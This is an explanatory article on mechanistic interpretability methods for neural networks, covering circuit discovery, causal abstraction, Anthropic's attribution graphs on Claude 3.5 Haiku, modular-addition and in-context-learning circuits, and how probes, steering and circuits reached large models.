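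The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate. Suppose the activation $h$ is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals $h$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. Patching would lower the metric from 1 to 0. But the slope at $h=3$ is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero and the search would discard an edge that matters. Averaging the slope from 0 to 3 gives $1/3$, and $1/3\times3$ gives the correct effect size of 1. Methods based on integrated gradients average the slope this way, which takes more passes through the model.

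A third approach uses gradient descent to learn which edges the model can do without. Barez and colleagues report that this usually finds smaller circuits, but that the result can change with settings such as the learning rate.

All of these methods return a list of parts or edges. They can show that a head in layer 8 matters to the indirect-object task, but not that it carries a pointer to the repeated name. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's graph that can reproduce the behaviour by itself, and a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm that people can understand. Good scores for necessity and sufficiency support the list, but the algorithm needs separate tests.

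### Testing the explanation

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that a group of heads passes on only the position of the repeated name. Their output on a sentence about Mary and John should then work just as well in a sentence about Anna and Paul, provided the repeated name is in the same position. The researcher makes every replacement the explanation allows and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The experiment with a different repeated name in the same position was a small test of this kind, and the duplicate-token and induction heads nearly passed it.

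Causal abstraction starts from the algorithm. The researcher writes it down as a small model with its own variables and states which activations correspond to each variable. For the names, one variable $P$ could record whether the first or the second name is repeated, and the algorithm would output the other one. The test then runs as follows:

1. Take a base sentence in which the second name, "John", is repeated. The algorithm outputs "Mary".
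2. Take a source sentence in which the first name is repeated.
3. Give $P$ its value from the source sentence while keeping the names of the base sentence. The algorithm now outputs "John".
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network, by copying the activations that are supposed to hold $P$ from the source run into the base run.
5. Check whether the network also answers "John".

This is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree. Makelov and colleagues were in effect testing a variable like $P$ when they swapped the name order along a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream.

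The test is stricter than checking that the network and the algorithm give the same answers to ordinary sentences, because many different algorithms would pass that check. The result still depends on the researcher's choices. Asiaee points out that when an algorithm has many variables, swapping each one with a probability of 0.1 is a much milder test than doing so with a probability of 0.5, so a score means little unless the paper states how the swaps were sampled.

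The correspondence between variables and activations can also be too flexible. If a researcher may use any function to translate activations into variables, the function itself could perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. For this reason, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks whether causal abstraction is enough for mechanistic interpretability.

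*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned interchange interventions into a training method. The method trains a network to give the same answers as a chosen algorithm after matching swaps of internal values in both. If the training error reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the algorithm in advance, so researchers have to guess it before they can test it.

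### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that produces guesses about a model's circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Each graph the method produces covers a single prompt, and its nodes are mostly features with recognisable meanings, such as "Texas", instead of whole attention heads or MLP blocks.

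The first of the method's four stages is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the output of the MLP blocks. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

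In the second stage, the researchers make the copy exact for one prompt. They add error nodes, which contain whatever the features did not reproduce, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has the same activations and output as Haiku on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

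$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold. Computing these edges for every active feature is the third stage, and gives the attribution graph.

Such a graph can have millions of edges, so the last stage is pruning. By default, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

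The graph describes the local replacement model, but Haiku might reach the same answer differently. So Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

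The graph contains both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-name features then feed into features for saying "Austin". The second route consists of direct edges from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

To check the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

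They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku's output was "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step. Damage to the model could explain a wrong answer, but it is unlikely to explain the model giving the right capital of the substituted state. The inhibition tests are weaker evidence because the researchers pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which does much more than remove them. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and direct effects on features before that layer therefore have to match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Haiku's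 output.

### How often the method works, and what it omits

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict experimental results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature when they ablated the first. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

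The biggest omission from the graphs is how the model decides where to attend. They show what information moves from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the graph traces the answer to the "B" in the list of options, but doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. This omission would be serious for the indirect-object circuit, because most of its explanation concerns where the name movers attend and why. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds these attention computations to the graphs, but leaves many questions about them open.

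Error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, are another gap because researchers can't trace them back any further. Haiku's transcoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what triggered the refusal.

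The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for "can't answer the question" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are inactive.

Features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers get around this by grouping features by hand, so the simple diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin partly reflects their judgement about which features belong together.

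### Does a circuit offer more than intervention evidence?

Each of these tests by itself supports only an intervention claim. A good circuit also connects many such results in one account and predicts new ones. Wang and colleagues' circuit implied that sentences with two repeated names would cause errors, although they had not used such sentences to find it. A steering vector that makes the model say "Mary" would not have implied this. Successful predictions of this kind provide the extra support for a mechanistic claim, and evidence from Pearl's third level isn't required.

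Joshi and colleagues dispute whether such evidence is available. They write that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In one example, they consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the outside factors behind the original run, make the change, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second step.

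For a language model, though, the first step is trivial, because the experimenter can record the prompt and any sampling noise. Asiaee and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) both treat everything else in the network as deterministic. So if rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation gives "Rome", the model would have output "Rome" in the original run if it had had that activation.

One open question that Joshi and colleagues list is when patching coincides with a counterfactual. It seems to do so always when the change is to stated activations on a recorded run. Their test of necessity, which checks whether ablating a part would have changed the output on a given input, takes one extra run. The corresponding question in medicine is hard because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but we can rerun a model as often as we like.

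Their warning applies more strongly to claims about concepts. The claim "If Haiku had believed that Dallas was in California, it would have said Sacramento" doesn't specify how to change the activations. Lindsey and colleagues had to choose which features to inhibit, which to activate and how strongly, and some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger intervention. Rerunning the model shows what that particular change does. Whether the change amounts to a different belief about Dallas depends on how well the features match the concepts, which rerunning the model doesn't test.

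A counterfactual question also has to specify what stays fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts any well-specified quantity about a network and its inputs as a causal query, but "Did the name movers cause the answer?" is not yet well specified. Two correct counterfactuals give different results, depending on whether later heads can change when the name movers are removed. If they can, the backup heads compensate and the logit difference falls by only 5%. If we hold the other heads' outputs fixed and change only the name movers' direct route to the output, the effect is large.

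We also cannot always chain such results together. Suppose that ablating feature A lowers feature B from 5 to 3, and that the answer changes only when B falls below 2. Ablating B lowers it to 0, which changes the answer, but ablating A has no effect on the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives this failure of transitivity as a second reason for caution. Tests of the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin would therefore not have been enough to show that the answer depended on the Dallas features. Lindsey and colleagues showed this separately by inhibiting those features, which changed Haiku's answer.

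## How complete, specific and unique circuits are

A complete mechanistic account of a behaviour would have to meet four conditions:

- It includes every part of the model that matters to the behaviour.
- It says what each part computes.
- It covers the whole range of inputs on which the behaviour occurs.
- It correctly predicts the output for new inputs and after new changes to the activations.

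The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small only partly meets these conditions because it leaves the MLP blocks unexplained and is based on a small set of sentence templates. The most complete accounts describe much smaller networks, each trained on a single task.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers could check every possible pair of inputs because there are only 12,769.

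The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation then has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two inputs into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
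3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score
$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}.$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One frequency isn't enough, because an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 at $k=14$. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

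This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of the logits, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the unexplained 5% made the network slightly worse. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

The account is less complete for individual neurons. A simple formula using a single frequency captures more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. The researchers left the other 79 neurons unchanged in this test. In another test, keeping only ten directions of the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, halved the loss, and removing those ten made the network worse than guessing. Any contribution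 the 79 neurons make to the right answer therefore seems to go through the same ten directions.

The mechanism also helped explain how the network learned. The network memorised its training pairs early but got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on those other pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circuit had formed gradually before the jump, between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

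Another network trained on the same problem may work differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found networks that add with a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", and others that run several algorithms in parallel.

### Proofs from a mechanism

Ablation tests usually replace the unexplained parts of a network with average or typical values, whereas a proof of a network's performance has to allow for the worst values those parts could take. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this stricter standard to 151 one-layer transformers without MLP blocks, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

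The single attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number n as to n − 1, and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually wins. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The table compares three of their 102 proof strategies. The networks' true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
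|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The split into attention, copying and a direct path | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing the mechanism makes the proof much shorter, but the guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention matched the explanation more closely, so researchers can use the guarantee to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple any causal-mechanistic explanation is, however researchers found it.

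The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small errors accumulate, and larger models multiply far more matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead.

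The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this project, thinks that even tiny networks remain hard to understand fully. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest model that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The modular-addition network has over 200,000. ARC lists modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding, but *AlgZoo* describes the field as not close to fully understanding the *AlgZoo* models. Whether an account of a network counts as "complete" therefore depends heavily on the standard used.

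### The same parts for every task

Nobody has explained a behaviour of a large language model this well. Published circuits for such models are usually scored for necessity or sufficiency, and neither score shows whether the circuit is specific to one task.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect on the answer. A part belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples. They then measured two things:

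- *Reuse* is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- The *specificity gap* is the fall in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall from removing the other tasks' circuits.

They did this with two discovery methods: attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

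| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but share few neurons from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so they did not combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons.

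The result for whole components is partly due to how coarse they are. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit has about 23 components. With integrated gradients, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the task circuits in the two Gemma models. Such circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks, so any two will overlap, and removing them would damage performance on almost any task.

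Addition was the one clear exception. Ablating the components of the addition circuit that were not in the circuit it was paired with removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks.

A lack of specificity undermines the idea that removing a circuit would remove one ability and leave the rest alone. It also means that a good necessity score, even compared with random parts, may only show that the circuit contains parts the model needs for everything. An explanation of what a part does can still be right, because a head that copies names could be useful for many tasks. Li and Subramani cite earlier work in which the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

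In Li and Subramani's comparison, the discovery method affected which parts a circuit contained more than the task did. They measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them. For whole components, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that integrated gradients found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

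### Many explanations of one small network

Two methods could disagree because one is wrong, or because several circuits pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for the second possibility in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

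Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not produce a unique explanation either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms on the network with interchange interventions. Both scored 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to think that a language model, which performs many tasks, allows fewer alternative explanations. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so rival explanations can differ on few inputs. But the problem also appears outside logic gates. The last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten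 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but a perfect score on the usual tests is not enough to show which algorithm the network uses.

### One task, several mechanisms

A single faithful circuit can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They scored each circuit's faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every circuit component ablated.

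| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture combined two mechanisms, with 15% of its connections coming only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit. Its faithfulness did not reveal this, since by that measure it looks at least as good as the other circuits on both tasks.

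The same thing could go unnoticed if a model handles different examples of one task differently. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

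The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A failure in one direction is weaker evidence, since the circuit for a harder variant may contain the whole circuit for an easier one. The box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals depend heavily on it. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their attribution scores before searching for circuits, and treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

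Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against inferring different mechanisms just because circuits look different. They studied a task in which the model repeats a sequence of tokens it has already seen, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

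Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between token groups also worked. Even repeated searches on the same group of tokens gave different circuits that did the same thing.

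Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to show that their tests could detect a real difference. In six of the networks, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts, and the tests found both the structural and the functional difference. The negative result for token frequency is therefore fairly convincing, though it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or between features inside one component.

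Two discovery methods may therefore have found the same mechanism even though their circuits overlap by only 0.23. The failures that Rai and colleagues report are harder to dismiss, because they come from running each circuit on the other variant rather than comparing lists of connections. A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. In the Pythia study, it rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected parts instead of only the connections the search selected.

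### A circuit for learning from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes one of the most detailed circuits published so far for a model with billions of parameters. It examines how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn made-up labels from a prompt. The prompt might contain complaints labelled "bar" and pleasant remarks labelled "foo", followed by a new sentence for the model to label.

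The circuit works like a lookup table. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them. A signal that some label has occurred more than once makes the readers attend to the labels instead of the start of the prompt. Another 24 heads, called "brakes", counteract the readers' bias toward the most recent label.

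Gao and Gao measured the model's preference for the right label as the log-probability of that label minus that of the wrong one. To test the circuit, they kept 67 named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the preference disappeared, and keeping the named heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none at all. But replacing about a thousand heads with such unusual values probably disrupted the later layers regardless of which heads were kept, so this result isn't good evidence against the circuit.

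The test distinguished the sets when the replacements came from prompts that used the same pair of labels. By then the circuit had grown to 79 heads. The researchers later added heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words, bringing the total to 189, about one in six of the model's 1,152. The table shows the change from the intact model, whose preference was 0.55 for symbol labels and 1.14 for rare-word labels.

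| Heads kept at the final position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random set of about that size | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Random set for comparison | −0.64 | −0.98 |

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But faithfulness, as defined for the indirect-object circuit, requires a small gap between the circuit and the intact model in either direction, and on these labels the 189 heads are further from the intact model than the 79 were. The omitted heads evidently matter, since on balance they suppress the answer. The circuit matches the intact model much better when the labels are meaningful words. The part of the preference that follows the examples was then only 0.16 below its intact value of 2.87.

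The test also covers only the last stage of the computation, because all other token positions ran normally, including those where the writers store the classes. Evidence for the earlier stage comes from separate patching experiments.

Other results support the explanation more strongly than the list of heads. On new prompts, removing 20 readers lowered the preference by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. The same general scheme appeared in all three models, although the heads in each role differed.

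Gao and Gao's most impressive prediction concerns the repetition signal. Small transformers they trained from scratch learned the lookup but not the signal. They reasoned that training had never penalised these networks for looking up a label that occurred only once. When they changed the training data so that such lookups failed, the signal appeared in all four networks that learned the task.

Some predictions failed. A formula for the readers' attention, fitted to prompts with 12 examples, worked when each class had only one example but not when the prompt had 18 examples. The account explains a good deal about how several parts interact, but it covers only two classes, short sentences and mostly single-token labels. It also leaves some routes unexplained, since only a quarter to a third of the repetition signal's effect on the answer goes through the readers in the way the circuit describes.

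### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a model to have simple circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token.

This made the neurons easier to interpret. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well and 50% for chance.

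Circuits were small as well. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 MLP neurons working, and 20% with those 11 removed. In 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95%, with a median of 12.

These numbers are less surprising given that only eight neurons can be active per layer and token, or about 400 across the whole sentence about Jack. The circuits also leave out the attention heads. Each circuit explains a single prediction, so it doesn't show how the model handles hunger or verbs in general.

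A circuit found in a sparse model may not exist in an ordinary one. Even networks with similar designs can learn different algorithms for modular addition. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP block to imitate a sparse one, each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so the two blocks could compute nearly the same function without having matching neurons.

Knowledge about the methods carries over to ordinary models more easily. In the sparse model, researchers know which vectors the MLP block adds up, so they can check whether a method finds them. Transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input, recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. This favours transcoders for work on ordinary models, where the same check isn't possible. But it also shows that transcoder features can differ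 noticeably from the model's own units, even in a small model built to suit them.

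## Whether "reached large models" means the same for each method

It is roughly right that people could use probes and steering vectors on large models years before they could use circuits. Researchers were already reading truthfulness from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, while recent tests of circuits stop at about 4 billion parameters. But a probe has "reached" a model once it predicts something from the activations, whereas a circuit has to account for what the model's parts compute.

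### Methods by date and model size

Probing is the oldest of the three methods. Barez and colleagues date its most productive years to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. BERT appeared near the end of this period, in versions with 110 and 340 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in 2023. Later that year, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues both read and steered Llama-2 chat models. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 29.9% of the time, while a direction read from its activations identified it up to 69.8% of the time. They reported steering scores on TruthfulQA only for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter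 versions. The 2024 revision of *The Geometry of Truth*, first released in October 2023, includes an intervention on a 70-billion-parameter model.

Two studies examined parts of large models surprisingly early. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) removed parts of a 66-billion-parameter model to see how many it needed for learning from examples in a prompt. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

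The last two rows of the table concern Anthropic models of unpublished size. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted sparse-autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model with some of them. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in 2025.

| Date | Method | Model and parameters | Behaviour or property | Claim established | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
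| By 2019 | Probes | BERT, 110 or 340 million | Grammar | Decoding | Labelled sentences |
| Nov 2022 | Circuit | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Naming the indirect object | Mechanistic, incomplete | 15 sentence templates |
| Dec 2022 | Removal of parts | 66 billion | Learning from examples in the prompt | Intervention | Selected language tasks |
| May 2023 | Steering | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Topic and sentiment of text | Intervention | Selected prompts |
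| Jul 2023 | Circuit | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Naming the letter of the right answer | Intervention, with a partial explanation of some heads | Six topics from one benchmark |
| Oct 2023 | Probe | Llama-2 chat, 70 billion | Truth of an answer | Decoding | TruthfulQA and other question sets |
| Oct 2023 | Steering | Llama-2 chat, 7 and 13 billion | Choosing true answers | Intervention | TruthfulQA |
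| By 2024 | Probe and steering | Llama-2, 70 billion | Truth of a statement | Decoding and intervention | Simple factual statements |
| Mid-2024 | Steering with features | Claude 3 Sonnet, unpublished | Various concepts | Intervention | Selected features and prompts |
| Mar 2025 | Circuits | Claude 3.5 Haiku, unpublished | Various, such as naming a state capital | Mechanistic, incomplete | One prompt per graph |

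Earlier examples may exist, especially of probes and steering at sizes between GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 70B.

### What the Chinchilla study explained

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. To do well, a model has to identify the right answer and output its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version output the right letter only 26% of the time, where chance is 25%, but scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers. The 70-billion version output the right letter 68% of the time, and it was the only version to beat chance on artificial questions that only required matching an option to a given word. The smaller versions therefore lacked the behaviour, though the researchers think this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard.

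They set aside how the model knows the answer and asked how it gets from the answer to the letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Because their outputs add up in the residual stream, a single run shows how much each part contributes directly to the scores of the four letters. For a part with output $f(p)$ on prompt $p$, the contribution is

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\,W_{ABCD}\,f(p),$$

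where $W_{ABCD}$ holds the output weights for A, B, C and D, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the final normalisation factor. Subtracting the average over the four letters leaves the part's preference among them.

32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 parts from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct letter, the model mostly gave the first prompt's letter. This is good evidence for an intervention claim about fewer than 1% of the model's parts.

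Some of the 45 are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Chinchilla can only move information forward through the text, and each letter comes before its answer, so the position of "B" can't hold information about the text of answer B. Preliminary experiments suggest that other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information to attend to the matching letter.

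An attention head computes a query at the position it writes to and a key at each position it could read from, and it attends where the two match. For the correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the varying part of the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should work whatever the items are called, so they changed the prompts to test this.

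| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers | Little difference |
| No introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. So the heads seem to use both a general signal for position in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. If the researchers had tested only ordinary questions, they would have reported a much simpler explanation.

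They also wrote a short program describing what a correct letter head does, but warn that its variable names are right only to a first approximation. They expect the details the program leaves out to matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

Some results remained puzzling. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when patched. When the right answer was B, patching almost any of the 45 parts alone lowered the score of the right letter, and the researchers did not know why. They also did not work out how the content gatherers find the right answer, what individual MLP neurons contribute, or what any of these parts do in ordinary text, and they described the rest of the circuit as "still undiscovered".

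### Counting any published result at a given size

If any published result counts, the lag between steering and circuits mostly disappears. The indirect-object circuit was published half a year before the steering of GPT-2 XL, although in a smaller model. Circuit work also came first at around 70 billion parameters, with the Chinchilla study in July 2023 and the Llama-2 steering results in October or later. The 66-billion-parameter study is earlier still, but removing parts of a model only shows which ones it can do without, not how the others work together.

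Steering again came before circuits on Anthropic's commercial models, where steering with features preceded attribution graphs by less than a year. Neither model's size is public, so this doesn't show a delay between the methods on models of equal size.

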